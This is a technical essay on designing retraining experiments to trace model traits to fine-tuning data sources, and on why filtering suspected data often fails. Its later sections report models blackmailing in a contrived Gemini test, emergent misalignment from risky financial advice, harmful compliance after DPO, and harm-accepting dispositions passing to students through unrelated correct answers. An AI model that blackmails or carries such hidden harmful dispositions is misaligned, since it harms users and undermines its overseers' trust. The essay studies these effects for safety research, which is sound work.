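With all the designs so far, the developer can list every subset before the first run. An adaptive design uses earlier results to choose later runs, so the developer can stop using compute on sources that already look inert. But the runs can't all happen at once. An SFT run for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model took 36 hours. With enough GPUs, a developer could finish 40 such runs in a day and a half by planning them all in advance, but choosing each run after seeing the last would take 60 days. As a compromise, the developer could run four batches of ten, which would take six days and allow three chances to revise the plan.

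### Bisection

Suppose exactly one of 32 sources raises the sycophancy rate, and the developer knows the rate without that source (the baseline). The developer trains on 16 of the sources. If the result is closer to the raised rate than to the baseline, the active source is probably among those 16. Otherwise, it is probably among the other 16. The developer then repeats the test with 8, 4, 2 and 1 of the remaining candidates, and finds the source in five runs.

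Noise can send the search into the wrong half. With run noise of 3 points and a 16-point effect, a run has to be off by 8 points to mislead the developer, which happens in about 0.4% of runs. For a 4-point effect, an error of 2 points is enough, which happens in about 25% of runs.

| Effect | Runs per halving | Total runs | Wrong turn at each halving | Right source at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
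| 16 points | 1 | 5 | 0.4% | 98% |
| 4 points | 1 | 5 | 25% | 23% |
| 4 points | 4 | 20 | 9% | 62% |
| 4 points | 9 | 45 | 2% | 89% |

These figures assume the developer has measured the baseline precisely. If the baseline came from a single run, the error rate for the 16-point effect would rise from 0.4% to 3%, and the same baseline error would affect all five decisions.

Bisection uses runs inefficiently when effects are small. A Plackett–Burman design for 32 sources takes 36 runs, all in parallel, and estimates each effect with a standard error of 1 point. The source with the largest estimate would be the right one about 96% of the time, compared with 89% for 45 runs of bisection. The Plackett–Burman design is more accurate because it uses every run to estimate every effect, while each bisection decision uses only the runs from its own halving.

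Even for the 16-point effect, an adaptive design doesn't reduce the number of runs if exactly one source is active. The developer could number the sources from 0 to 31 in five-digit binary, then include a source in the first run if its first digit is 1, in the second run if its second digit is 1, and so on. The results would give the five digits of the active source's number, and the developer could do all five runs at the same time.

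Adaptive designs start to save runs when several sources may have large effects. After finding one, the developer trains on the other 31 and, if the rate is still high, searches again. With two active sources of 16 points each, this takes about 12 runs, a third as many as the Plackett–Burman design needs.

Training every run on the same total amount of data can also help an adaptive search. *Compressive Binary Search* (2012) describes a halving method that finds the one nonzero entry in a long list of numbers from noisy measurements, and shows that it improves on any non-adaptive method. It does better because it puts more weight on each remaining entry as the list shrinks. With a fixed amount of data per run, each remaining source's share likewise doubles at every halving, so a trait that grows with the share becomes easier to detect. However, the last run then measures the effect of training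 on one source alone, which may be a poor guide to its effect in the full recipe.

### How the search goes wrong

Bisection assumes that one source causes the trait regardless of what else is in the run. Suppose instead that sources C and D raise the rate by 12 points, but only together. At some point, the halving separates them. After that, no run contains both, so every result is near the baseline and the developer always moves to the untested half. The search ends at an essentially arbitrary source.

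Searching by removal avoids this problem. The developer starts from the full recipe and leaves out half of the candidates at a time, keeping everything else. Removing either C or D lowers the rate, so the search ends at one of them. But searching by removal fails when two sources are each enough to cause the trait. Once they are in different halves, one of them is always in the run, so the rate never falls and the search again ends at an arbitrary source. Searching by inclusion would find one of the two, but deleting it would not remove the trait.

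Two more runs can reveal these mistakes. One trains on the named source alone, and the other on everything except that source.

| What the search has found | Named source alone | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| The only cause | Raised | Baseline |
| One of two sources needed together | Baseline | Baseline |
| One of several sufficient causes | Raised | Raised |
| An inert source | Baseline | Raised |

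### Adaptive group testing

Bisection is a special case of adaptive group testing, in which each test shows whether a chosen group contains any active sources. The general version keeps a probability for each possible set of active sources instead of discarding half of the candidates after each test.

For example, suppose one of 32 sources has a 4-point effect and a run on 16 of them scores 3 points above the baseline. That result is 1.56 times as likely if the active source is among the 16 as if it isn't, so the probability that it is among them rises from 50% to 61%. Bisection would discard the other 16 sources, but here there is still a 39% chance that the active source is one of them, and later runs can correct a misleading result.

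In *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing using Bayesian Sequential Experimental Design*, Cuturi, Teboul and Vert (2020) choose the next group by mutual information, the expected reduction in uncertainty about which sources are active. The best group is usually about as likely as not to contain an active source. If each source independently has a 5% chance of being active, that means a group of 13 or 14.

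Their tests have yes-or-no outcomes. Hellsten, Hvarfner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Axis-Aligned Subspaces for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization with Group Testing*, extend the method to numerical results, which suits a trait rate better. They compare each result with the result from a default setting and judge whether the difference looks like noise or like the larger changes that active inputs produce. After each test they update the probability that each input is active, and they stop when every input is almost certainly active or inactive. Many groups are often about equally informative, so the method can also choose a batch to test in parallel.

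On synthetic functions with a few active inputs among hundreds, the method found every active input in all ten repetitions, using between 39 and 112 tests. It wrongly flagged inactive inputs only 0.05% of the time. But high noise and a larger number of active inputs each slowed it down a lot. It has to estimate the noise first, which takes about 30 extra evaluations for 100 inputs and assumes that no more than about ten are active. On a problem where most of the 180 inputs probably mattered, it did worse than methods that don't try to identify the active ones.

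*Noisy Adaptive Group Testing via Noisy Binary Search* (Teo and Scarlett, 2021) also halves groups, but uses a form of binary search that tolerates wrong answers. In the paper's experiments, this method needed significantly fewer tests than the best non-adaptive strategies. Neither method has an obvious way to handle sources that cancel each other or act only in combination, because both treat a group as active whenever it contains an active member.

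### Screening in rounds

Han and colleagues developed a method called Sequential Supersaturated Screening, which drops factors over several rounds. In each round, the experimenter:

1. adds runs equal to a set fraction of the number of undecided factors, and chooses their settings by computer so that the columns of the whole design have small positive correlations;
2. fits LASSO to all the runs so far, with a separate baseline for each round in case conditions have changed;
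3. ranks the undecided factors by the size of their coefficients and finds the largest gap in the ranking;
4. accepts the factors above the gap as active, and drops the lowest-ranked of the others.

The experimenter drops fewer factors when there are few runs per factor, but can drop all factors with a coefficient of zero at once. In one simulated example with 80 factors, the method found all five active ones in 49 runs.

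| Round | Undecided at the start | New runs | Accepted | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 40 | 2 | 64 |
| 2 | 14 | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The main comparison was with a single LASSO fit to a one-batch design with the same number of runs. The average results for 80 factors are below. Effect sizes assume run noise of 3 points.

| | In rounds | One batch |
|---|---|---|
| Largest effect 24 points: inert factors selected | 1.6 | 14.8 |
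| Largest effect 24 points: active factors missed | 14% | 3% |
| Largest effect 12 points: inert factors selected | 3.0 | 12.3 |
| Largest effect 12 points: active factors missed | 43% | 25% |

Both methods used the same number of screening runs, so any saving comes from the follow-up runs. Han and colleagues want to fit a model with curvature and all the pairwise interactions. That model has 28 coefficients for 6 factors but 210 for 19, so a short list saves many runs. A developer who only wants to remeasure main effects would need 8 runs to follow up 6 sources and 20 to follow up 19, after about 58 screening runs either way. Saving 12 runs out of 78 is probably not worth missing more of the active sources.

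The choice of runs mattered, in addition to working in stages. Han and colleagues also tried a simpler method that used random subsets and kept the better half of the factors at each stage. With the same number of runs, it led to worse final settings in every comparison.

When interactions dominated, ranking factors by linear coefficients failed. Four other ranking methods missed 52% to 72% of the active factors.

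The method also changes which effect later runs measure, because it holds each accepted factor at the setting that gives the higher response. In the seven-source example, it would probably accept A first and include it in every later run. Those runs would then measure B's effect with A present, which is 12 points, instead of B's main effect, which is 8.

### A policy trained on simulated experiments

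*Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (Lejeune Herman, Strouwen and colleagues, 2026) trains a small neural network to choose each run. The network learns from thousands of simulated experiments to pick the runs that reveal the most about which factors are active. In these simulations, a few factors are active, and two factors can interact only if both have main effects. In a real experiment, the network takes a summary of the results so far and outputs the next combination of factors. After the last run, a separate calculation gives the probability that each factor is active and a range for its effect.

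The most informative comparison is with a static design, a fixed set of runs optimized under the same assumptions. One simulated problem had 15 factors, about three of them active. Methods were scored by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when a method finds more of the active factors and selects fewer inert ones. With four runs, the adaptive method scored 0.16 and the static design 0.03, but a simple method that prunes factors in stages scored 0.29. With eight runs, the adaptive method had the highest score, 0.45, though its lead over the pruning method was within the noise. From ten runs onwards, it had no clear advantage over the static design, and with 16 runs it scored 0.78 and the static design 0.80.

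A second simulation fixed the number of runs at 16 and varied the number of factors. The adaptive method did better than the static design only when there were more factors than runs. With 26 factors, 30% of the factors it selected were inert, compared with 38% for the static design. For interactions, the adaptive method was clearly better only with six factors and 14 runs, where it scored 0.55 and the static design scored 0.48.

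Lejeune Herman and colleagues explain this pattern by separating information about which factors are active from information about how large their effects are. In a linear model with normally distributed noise, once the active factors are known, the precision of the effect estimates depends only on which combinations the experimenter ran, so looking at the results can't improve it. Adaptivity can therefore help narrow down which factors are active, but a good fixed design measures their effects just as well.

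The simulated data in these comparisons also followed the method's assumptions. Real training runs won't follow them exactly, so the gains could easily be smaller.

### Searching for the best mixture

Many adaptive methods aim to find a good mixture, not to explain a trait. Bayesian optimization is the standard one. It fits a model that predicts the result of any mixture along with the uncertainty of that prediction, and then chooses the mixture with the largest expected improvement. If lower rates are better, the expected improvement is

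E[max(0, best rate so far − new rate)]

A result that is worse than the current best counts as zero. Suppose the best sycophancy rate so far is 12%:

| Mixture | Predicted rate | Standard deviation | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 13% | 3 points | 0.76 points |
| Q | 12% | 0.5 points | 0.20 points |
| R | 22% | 3 points | 0.0003 points |

The developer would train on P next and almost never on R, even though the two predictions are equally uncertain. That makes sense if the goal is to find a low rate. But R may be the mixture with a lot of preference-style chat, in which case training on it would show how much that source matters.

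In *ADMIRE-BayesOpt*, Chen, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) applied this method to language models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on 256 mixtures of the 17 datasets in the Tulu 3 SFT data, for 460 runs in total. When it used only runs of the 7-billion-parameter model, Bayesian optimization found the best mixture for average benchmark performance with about half the compute needed when choosing mixtures at random and fitting a linear regression. For pretraining mixtures, it needed a little over half as much compute as random search.

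The team measured these savings by replaying finished runs. At each step, the method chose only from mixtures that already had results, which is easier than choosing from all possible proportions. For the 7-billion-parameter model, there were only 76 such mixtures.

The same runs show how optimization differs from attribution. The mixture with the best average score was near the bottom on HumanEval, the coding test, so a search for a good average can easily miss a change in one trait. The team estimated which datasets mattered for each benchmark by analysing all the runs, whose mixtures they had drawn at random. Scores on IFEval, for example, depended strongly on the dataset written for the skill it tests and on another called No Robots. If the team had kept only the runs that the search selected, they would have had much less variation from which to estimate such effects.

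*MixAtlas* (2026) generates candidate mixtures that cover the whole range of proportions, but this does not solve the problem, because attribution depends on which mixtures the developer trains on.

In *MOSAIC*, Dou and Yang (2026) let an AI agent choose the next data mixture based on the last model's errors. In each of five rounds, they fine-tuned the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a million tokens. The data came from three sources: safety conversations, harmless requests that seem risky, and instructions with checkable requirements. The three scores run from 1 to 5, and higher is better.

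| Round | Shares of safety, harmless and instruction data | Safety | Avoiding needless refusals | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 2.76 | 4.67 | 3.43 |
| 0 | 50 / 30 / 20% | 3.23 | 3.64 | 3.53 |
| 1 | 40 / 40 / 20% | 3.39 | 3.80 | 3.57 |
| 2 | 35 / 45 / 20% | 4.46 | 4.33 | 3.70 |
| 3 | 35 / 45 / 20% | 3.97 | 4.30 | 3.58 |
| 4 | 35 / 45 / 20% | 4.67 | 4.41 | 3.65 |

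The final model was a reasonable compromise. On an independent test, one kind of attack succeeded 63% of the time, down from 91% for the original model, and needless refusals did not generally rise. The same attack succeeded only 17% of the time against a model trained on one random mixture, but that model refused far more harmless requests and became much worse at following instructions. Dou and Yang did not compare their agent with random search or Bayesian optimization, so the experiment can't show how many runs the agent saved.

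These rounds would be nearly useless as an attribution experiment. The share of instruction data never changed, so its effect is unknown. The other two shares always added up to 80%, so their effects cannot be separated. The safety score rose as the share of safety data fell, but this doesn't show that safety data makes models less safe, because the agent also changed which examples it drew from each source. Dou and Yang attribute the differences between rounds 2, 3 and 4 to those choices. With one run per round, some of the differences could also be noise.

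### Bias from choosing runs after seeing results

Choosing runs adaptively can bias even a simple average. Suppose two sources are equally harmful, and the developer trains once on each and then repeats only the one that looked worse. An unluckily high first result gets averaged with a new run, but an unluckily low one is left uncorrected. With run noise of 3 points, each source's estimate is 0.4 points too low on average, although the estimate for whichever source looked worse is 0.8 points too high on average. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) prove in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that the downward bias occurs under quite general conditions.

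Using earlier results to decide when to stop also makes p-values misleading. A developer who tests an effect at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, and stops at the first significant result, will get a false positive about 14% of the time. Requiring p < 0.016 at each of the five tests reduces this to 5%. The developer has to fix the number of tests and the threshold before starting.

The damage isn't always serious. In the simulations for *Adaptive Experimental Design Using Shrinkage Estimators* (2026), the experiment chose its allocation adaptively, yet intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 93% to 95% of the time. Those intervals came from a single analysis at the end. Lejeune Herman and colleagues found slightly low coverage for active main effects, between 92% and 93%, but only 75% for active interactions.

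One remedy is to include some randomly chosen subsets in every batch. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (2019) describes how to correct the bias by weighting each result in inverse proportion to the probability of choosing that run. These probabilities must be known and above zero. Bisection and expected improvement normally pick one option with certainty, which gives every other option a probability of zero. If two runs in every batch of ten are random, the developer also gets a small set of results that the search did not influence.

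A developer can also simulate the entire search many times, including the rule for choosing runs, to see how much the estimates vary. *Simulation-Based Inference for Adaptive Experiments* (2025) reports narrower intervals from this approach than from three alternatives, with similar coverage. For retraining, the simulation would need a realistic model of how sources affect the trait, which is usually what the developer is trying to find out.

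The simplest remedy is to reserve part of the budget for a confirmation batch. The developer uses the adaptive runs only to choose a shortlist of sources, then tests the shortlist in a fixed design with new seeds and estimates the effects from these new runs alone. For up to eight sources, a 16-run resolution IV design would measure each main effect with a standard error of 1.5 points, and all 16 runs could be done in parallel.

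## When removing the suspected data does not remove the trait

Developers who find the sources with the largest effects usually delete them and retrain. Many others skip the experiment and delete whatever looks responsible. Either way, the trait sometimes remains. The deleted data may still have contributed to it, because the remaining data may be enough to produce the trait, or the model may have had it before this stage of training began.

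### Filtering Olmo 3's fine-tuning data

Rosser and Lee tested deletion on the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3. To reduce the compute needed for retraining, they started each run from the mid-trained checkpoint and trained only a LoRA, a small set of weights added to the frozen original model. The training set was a 1% sample of the SFT data, about 25,000 examples, with the same balance of categories as the full set.

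They chose seven traits that were stronger after fine-tuning than before:

- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning politically liberal
- favouring the Chinese government's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

Each trait had 100 test questions and its own rubric, which a Claude model applied.

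Rosser and Lee scored every training example by how much it seemed to contribute to each trait. They used four attribution methods: a language model that read and rated each example, a probe (a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations), a comparison of activations before and after fine-tuning, and a gradient-based method called EK-FAC. They removed the 10% of examples with the highest scores, retrained, and compared the result with a model retrained after removing a random 10%. They then repeated this with 25%.

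Refusal was the only trait that targeted removal clearly reduced. For the others, removing the highest-scoring 10% of examples generally did no better than removing a random 10%, and removing 25% still left most of the trait. Most surprisingly, removing the 2,500 highest-scoring examples did not make the model tell users any less often that their feelings were valid, even though only about 50 examples (0.2%) contained "valid" together with a word like "feelings" or "concern".

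Deleting the examples that the probe linked to ethical frameworks reduced that trait, but the training run had failed. The model scored like the mid-trained checkpoint on all the other traits too, because fine-tuning had barely turned it into an assistant. Measuring several traits in every run makes this kind of false success easy to spot.

For the both-sides trait, Rosser and Lee also removed examples step by step, in the order the language model ranked them. The trait declined, but just as quickly as when they removed examples at random. The amount of data left seemed to matter more than which examples were left.

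They then trained on coding problems alone, and separately on reasoning and science problems alone. Six of the seven traits still appeared, although bold formatting and validating feelings were weaker. The seventh, refusal, did not increase. Refusal returned when they mixed the coding data with the examples that the judge or the probe had ranked in the top 25% for refusal, and it was higher than in the model trained without the top 10%. Because removing these examples lowered refusal and adding them restored it, the evidence that they teach refusal is much stronger than from either test alone.

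Editing the training examples to strip the asterisks that mark bold text did not reduce the share of answers with bold text.

### A control with known bad data

Poor attribution scores could explain these results. To check, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. They removed half of the 12,000 examples in several ways and measured how often the retrained model gave misaligned answers.

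| How they chose the 6,000 examples to remove | Risky examples left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 6,000 | 18.7% |
| At random | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| Comparison of activations | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| Language model judge | 163 | 0% |
| True labels | 0 | 0% |

The judge and the probe clearly worked. EK-FAC did not clearly beat random removal, because each rate comes from 800 answers and has a sampling error of about 1 point, not counting variation between seeds. Comparing activations left slightly more of the risky examples in the data than EK-FAC did, but the retrained model gave misaligned answers half as often, so the risky examples may differ in how much misalignment they cause.

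The control shows that some of these scores can find a distinctive bad dataset that makes up half the data. Finding the cause of a liberal lean among 25,000 varied examples is much harder. A closer control would plant the risky advice in the Olmo data as perhaps 2% of the examples and then remove 10%.

### Objections from readers

One reader of *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* welcomed an experimental test of what practitioners already suspected, but called the post's title mildly misleading. In the discussion, one of the researchers agreed that the work isn't relevant to filtering pretraining data. That limit matters because deleting a topic from all of pretraining leaves the model far fewer other places to learn it.

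Another reader questioned the result on bold text after a quick replication, done with Claude's help, in which removing bold from the right examples did reduce the trait. The reader thought the original test had edited only the coding data, although the post describes editing all the training data. Rosser and Lee had measured a rise in bold from 29% to 96% during fine-tuning, but the reader found that the mid-trained checkpoint already used bold in 69% of its answers when prompts followed the usual chat format. If that is right, fine-tuning could account for at most 27 of the 67 percentage points. The reader warned that the replication could be wrong in subtle ways and asked for the code.

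A third objection was that Olmo 3's mid-training data already includes a lot of material resembling the SFT data. It contains the Tulu 3 dataset, part of which the Olmo team reused for SFT. Deleting an example from the SFT data may therefore leave the same example, or a very similar one, in the mid-training data.

Rosser and Lee had partly anticipated this. They repeated the removals for two traits, starting from the checkpoint before mid-training and training for four times as long. Filtering worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings at 10%, but the models that scored lower on the traits were often worse at answering as assistants too.

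Another limitation is that the fine-tuning used only 1% of the data, which may do little beyond teaching the model to answer as an assistant. On a separate check, the fine-tuned model gave a usable answer only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published Olmo 3 reasoning model. Full training could teach more specific habits, and removing data might then have more effect. The test was also too small to detect modest reductions. If each answer counts as yes or no, 100 questions give a sampling error of up to 5 points per run, or 7 points for the difference between two runs.

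### Habits that fine-tuning only brings out

Rosser and Lee's best guess is that the model had already learned most of the seven traits, as part of one or more assistant personas, and that fine-tuning only made it adopt a persona more consistently. Almost any assistant-like data could do that, including coding problems.

They tested the idea by making the mid-trained checkpoint start its reasoning with "Okay", as it often did in its assistant-like answers. For some traits, this closed the whole gap between the checkpoint and the fine-tuned model. A considerable gap remained for bold formatting, validating feelings and refusal, the three traits that coding data alone had produced weakly or not at all.

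In another test, they cut off a response from the published model just before the trait appeared and had the mid-trained checkpoint continue it. The checkpoint usually produced the trait, except for refusal and validating feelings, so fine-tuning seems to have taught those two. Refusal was easy to filter out but validating feelings was not, so whether fine-tuning taught a trait can't fully explain how easy it is to filter out.

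Both tests take far less compute than retraining. A developer should run them first, because if the starting checkpoint already has the trait, the trait may not come from any of the sources used in the next stage.

### Removals that worked

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) reports a more successful removal from the preference data for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2. The model refused harmful requests after SFT, but after DPO it complied with many of them if they ended with a formatting instruction such as "no more than 50 words". For one request to spread false information about a competitor, the instruction raised compliance from 0% to 95%.

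Xiao and Aranguri used a probe to rank the 378,000 preference pairs by how well they matched this change. In the top-ranked pairs, the preferred response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused. They then edited the data in three ways and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint.

| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Drop the top 30,000 pairs | 63% |
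| Swap the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs | 78% |
| Drop every pair with a response from four of the 20 models that wrote the data | 84% |

They tested these changes on 120 real user requests, with 100 answers to each. Dropping the 30,000 pairs did not noticeably hurt mathematics or instruction following, but swapping them slightly lowered the mathematics score. Both changes slightly increased refusals of harmless requests.

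Dropping a preference pair removes its influence, while swapping its chosen and rejected responses reverses that influence. If effects were proportional, swapping would reduce the trait twice as much as dropping. Swapping actually reduced it only slightly more, partly because the trait's rate can't fall below zero.

The 84% figure warrants more caution. Goodfire tried four ranking methods, each of which picked a different set of four models, and the figure comes from the set whose removal worked best. Removing that set also took out much more data than removing the top 30,000 pairs. If all 20 models appeared equally often, about 37% of the pairs would involve at least one of the four, compared with 8% for the top 30,000.

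Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, removed the fifth of the Tulu 3 data whose gradients best matched those of unsafe responses. Models from three families became harder to jailbreak after training on the rest and largely kept their other skills.

All of these successes, including the exception in the Olmo 3 study, concern refusing or complying with harmful requests. Such behaviour may be easier to remove because relatively few examples teach it directly. In Olmo 2, the compliance also appeared during the training stage that the researchers edited. Neither condition holds for a liberal lean or a habit of presenting both sides.

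### Ten interchangeable causes

Redundancy can hide a cause even if the experiment has no noise. Suppose ten sources together raise the sycophancy rate from 10% to 34%. They could do this in at least three ways, which give very different results when a run includes only some of them:

| Number of the ten sources in the run | 0 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each source adds 2.4 points | 10% | 12.4% | 22% | 31.6% | 34% |
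| Any one source is enough | 10% | 34% | 34% | 34% | 34% |
| All ten sources are necessary | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 34% |

Leave-one-out compares the last two columns. If any one source is enough, it gives an effect of zero for all ten, and a developer could wrongly conclude that none of them matters. If all ten are necessary, it gives 24 points for each. Add-one-in compares the first two columns and gives 24 points for each source if any one is enough, and zero if all ten are necessary.

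Random subsampling can also fail if any one source is enough, because a source then matters only when the other nine are absent. At an inclusion fraction of p, its average effect is

24 × (1 − p)⁹ points

The effect is 0.05 points at p = 0.5 and 9.3 points at p = 0.1. For N runs with run noise σ, the standard error is σ/√(N·p(1 − p)), which rises from 2σ/√N to 3.3σ/√N. Lowering p from 0.5 to 0.1 therefore makes the effect about 200 times larger but the standard error only 1.7 times larger.

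The real standard error at p = 0.1 is larger than the formula gives, because about 35% of the runs contain none of the ten sources and a linear regression can't fully reproduce the jump from 10% to 34% when the first one appears. With run noise of 3 points, each estimate would reach two standard errors after about 40 runs at p = 0.1 and about 65,000 at p = 0.5.

Add-one-in does better still, needing only 11 runs to estimate 24 points for each source, with a standard error of 4.2. But it detects no effect when all ten sources are necessary. A developer who doesn't know which case applies should include both runs with very few of the suspected sources and runs with nearly all of them. Every run should also contain the same neutral data, so that even a model trained on none of the suspected sources learns to answer as an assistant.

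Runs with five of the ten sources are also useful because they need fewer repeats. By the earlier rule of thumb, distinguishing a leave-one-out effect of 2.4 points from zero takes about 25 runs per arm. With five sources included, the first two rows of the table differ by 12 points, so one run of each kind would be enough.

The developer could also delete all ten sources at once, which would reveal their joint effect in every row of the table. But the list has to be complete. If any one source is enough to keep the rate at 34% and the developer suspected only nine of them, deleting those nine would leave the rate unchanged.

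Real training data can be this redundant. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 5,900 examples of career advice, all of them harmful, using 12 seeds for each condition.

| Training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| All the bad advice | About 45% |
| Without a random 20% | About 45% |
| Without the 20% that an attribution score ranked most influential | About 40% |
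| Without the 20% that it ranked least influential | Almost 55% |

Training on only 5% of the examples, fewer than 300, produced about the same rate as training on all of them. Training on 1% was enough only if the examples were repeated to keep the number of training steps the same, and even then the result depended on which 1% was used.

The examples clearly differ, since removing different fifths of the data gave misalignment rates about 15 points apart. But removing even the best-chosen fifth lowered the rate by only 5 points. An experiment on sources that divided this dataset into 20 equal parts and left out one at a time would probably show almost no effect, although nearly any part could cause the misalignment alone.

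### Same prompts, different responses

Deleting an example removes both its prompt and its response. In 2026, the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind described a design that keeps the prompts but replaces the responses with ones written by a different model.

The team studied three traits of Gemini models: date confusion, in which the model doubts that the year is really 2026; blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario; and negative emotion when a user keeps telling the model that it is wrong. They took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and fine-tuned the base model of Gemini 3 Flash on different sets of responses to them. One set came from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Another was Olmo's original data, which two other models had written, and two more came from Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1.

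Date confusion and blackmail persisted with Gemini's responses but not with the other three sets of responses. Because the prompts and the starting model were the same, the responses must have caused the difference. Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team switched from Gemini's prompts to Olmo's, and it hardly depended on where the responses came from.

The team then looked for smaller sets of prompts that mattered. For date confusion, they selected the 734 prompts for which either model's response mentioned a date. They trained on Gemini's responses to these prompts and Olmo's responses to the rest, then did the reverse. They also dropped the 734 prompts entirely. The results were roughly as follows:

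| Responses to the 734 date prompts | Gemini wrote the other responses | Olmo's data supplied the other responses |
|---|---|---|
| From Gemini | Trait appears | Trait appears |
| Dropped | Trait appears | No trait |
| From Olmo's data | No trait | No trait |

A set of examples is sufficient for a trait if the trait appears with that set and without the rest, and necessary if the trait disappears without it. In the swapping experiment, Gemini's responses to the date prompts were both sufficient and necessary. But dropping the same prompts had almost no effect, because the other Gemini responses still produced the trait.

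The middle row explains the apparent contradiction. Gemini's other responses can produce date confusion if nothing in the training data counteracts it. Olmo's responses to the date prompts do counteract it, presumably because they show the model treating dates normally. Swapping therefore removes examples of the trait and adds examples of the opposite. Gemini's responses to the date prompts are necessary for the trait when the alternative is Olmo's responses, but not when those prompts are simply left out.

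For blackmail, the corresponding set was 540 prompts for which either model role-played. The team interprets this to mean that Gemini tends to play along with contrived scenarios, and that a student model that learns this tendency also learns to blackmail in the test. But nearly every set the team tried affected the blackmail rate, and Gemini's responses to 89 prompts about potentially harmful requests were enough to raise it. The blackmail results were also noisier, so it is uncertain exactly which prompts belong in these sets.

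*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) provides independent evidence that the writer of the responses matters, even when the subject of the training data is unrelated to the trait. Tang and Yen trained one version of Qwen3-32B to accept risks of harm to people and another to avoid them. Both versions then answered the same questions, mostly about science and mathematics, and Tang and Yen kept only the correct answers. They fine-tuned smaller models on these answers and tested those models in scenarios where achieving a goal could harm someone.

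A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model avoided the harmful option 59% of the time after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher and 31% after learning from the harm-accepting one. None of the training data contained harmful requests or refusals, so a filter would have had nothing obvious to remove. The effect was weaker and less consistent when the teachers were Mistral models.

Tang and Yen also traced part of the cause to specific positions within the responses. At about 2% of positions, the teacher that wrote the response would choose a different next word from the other teacher. Excluding those positions from training reduced the gap between the two students from 28 to 20 points for the Qwen model, and from 23 to 10 for a Granite model. Excluding the same number of random positions did not consistently reduce the gap. A 300-token response contains about six such positions. If they are spread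 through most responses, no small set of examples is responsible, and deleting whole examples can't remove the trait without also removing useful content.

### Competing explanations

Google DeepMind lists seven possible reasons why filtering fails. The last column gives each reason's status as an explanation of date confusion and blackmail, based on the team's experiments.

| Explanation | How it would work | Status |
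|---|---|---|
| Mild examples | The filter misses weak versions of the trait, and the model generalizes from them | Open |
| Subliminal learning | Responses carry the trait even when their content has nothing to do with it | Doubtful, according to the team |
| Persona from pretraining | The responses lead the model to identify as Gemini and adopt what it has read about Gemini | Open, but not in its simplest form |
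| Persona from fine-tuning | The remaining responses fit an assistant that also has the trait | Open |
| Missing prompts | No training prompt settles how to behave in the test, so the model falls back on pretraining | Rejected as the main cause |
| Bad prompts | The choice of prompts causes the trait, whatever the responses | Rejected as the main cause |
| Fixed in pretraining | Any fine-tuning data would lead to the trait | Rejected |

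The three rejections follow from the first experiment, in which changing only the responses made the two traits disappear. They apply only to these traits, so missing or bad prompts could still explain negative emotion.

The team doubts subliminal learning because earlier work had mostly found it between models with the same initial weights, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had different initial weights. Tang and Yen's results weaken that argument. Their students had different base models from the teachers, and some came from different model families, yet the disposition still transferred through correct answers to unrelated questions.

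The three Gemini traits did not appear and disappear together, which is evidence against the simplest version of the pretraining persona. They should have done so if the model had learned a single fact, "I am Gemini", and all three traits followed from it.

When a trait remains after filtering, it is hard to tell whether the data still contains mild examples of it or evokes a persona that has it. After the date prompts are removed, the remaining Gemini responses might contain faint signs of date confusion, or they might be typical of the kind of assistant that has it. Rosser and Lee's coding experiment supports the persona explanation for some traits, since coding problems seem unlikely to contain even mild political opinions. A reader of their post suggested that the features that evoke a persona are spread across the text in ways people can't interpret, and asked how anyone could disprove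 this.

A developer could test part of the idea by training on the same coding problems with solutions from a model that lacks the liberal lean. If the lean disappeared, Rosser and Lee's original solutions must have carried it or brought it out. If it remained, the prompts or the starting checkpoint would more likely explain it.

### What each test can reject

A developer can remove the suspected set S, add it to neutral data, replace its responses, or vary its amount. Each result rules out a different claim:

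| Test | Result | Claim that the result rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove S from the full recipe | No change | S is necessary |
| | The trait falls | The remaining data produces the whole trait without S |
| Add S to neutral data | No change | S is sufficient |
| | The trait rises | S has no effect |
| Replace the responses in S | No change | The trait depends on S having its original responses rather than the new ones |
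| | The trait falls | The prompts and the starting checkpoint produce the trait whatever the responses |
| Vary the amount of S | The same rate at every amount above zero | The effect is proportional to the amount |
| | A gradual rise | The trait switches on at one threshold |

A difference that isn't statistically significant is not enough to show that removing S had no effect. With run noise of 3 points and one run per arm, the true drop could still be 8 points even if the measured difference is zero. Before concluding that S is unnecessary, the developer should do enough runs to rule out the smallest drop that would matter.

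A removal experiment also needs a comparison run that removes the same amount of data at random, because losing any large part of the data can weaken a trait. In the control with risky financial advice, random removal lowered the rate by about 5 points. Without that comparison, EK-FAC's drop of 6.6 points would have looked like a success.

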